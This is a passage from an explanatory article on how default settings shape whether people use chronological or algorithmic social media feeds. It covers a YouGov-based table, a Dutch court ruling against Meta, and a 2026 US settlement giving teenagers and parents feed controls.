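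A stated preference is also weak evidence of what someone would do if the other feed were already on the screen. The 28 per cent who preferred neither would presumably stay with whichever feed they were given, and many of the others might not bother to switch. The table applies YouGov's figures to both defaults.

| Default feed | On the chronological feed if everyone acts on their preference | If only half of those who want to switch do so |
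|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 46% | 23% |
| Chronological | 74% | 87% |

Given the same opinions, the share of people on the chronological feed ranges from 23 to 87 per cent. Before the trial on X, where the algorithmic feed was the default, about 24 per cent of participants used the chronological feed. That is close to the lowest figure, but the match may well be a coincidence because the participants were regular X users rather than the general public.

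The Amsterdam orders did not change the default, so a Dutch user who has never touched the setting still gets the profiled feed. The judge objected to apps that undo a user's choice, although Tech Policy Press' *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement* describes the ruling as one against "automatic algorithmic feeds". The number of Dutch users who have switched since January 2026 would be better evidence than any poll, because the option is now easy to reach and stays selected. Fabbri notes that the Commission has been seeking outside experts to help it learn how often people use such controls.

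American states have gone further for teenagers. In August 2026 Meta agreed to a settlement with 51 attorneys general, subject to court approval. It gives users under 18 the option of a non-personalised feed, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026) adds that Meta must show teenagers prompts with clear options to turn the personalised feed off. Such prompts are the kind of challenge that the Dutch judge declined to order, and they reach people who would never have opened the settings.

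The American privacy group EPIC reports that the settlement also lets parents make the chronological feed a teenager's default. Meta then has to keep the parent's choice, so a parent can override the preference of a sixteen-year-old who likes the algorithmic feed and can't switch back.
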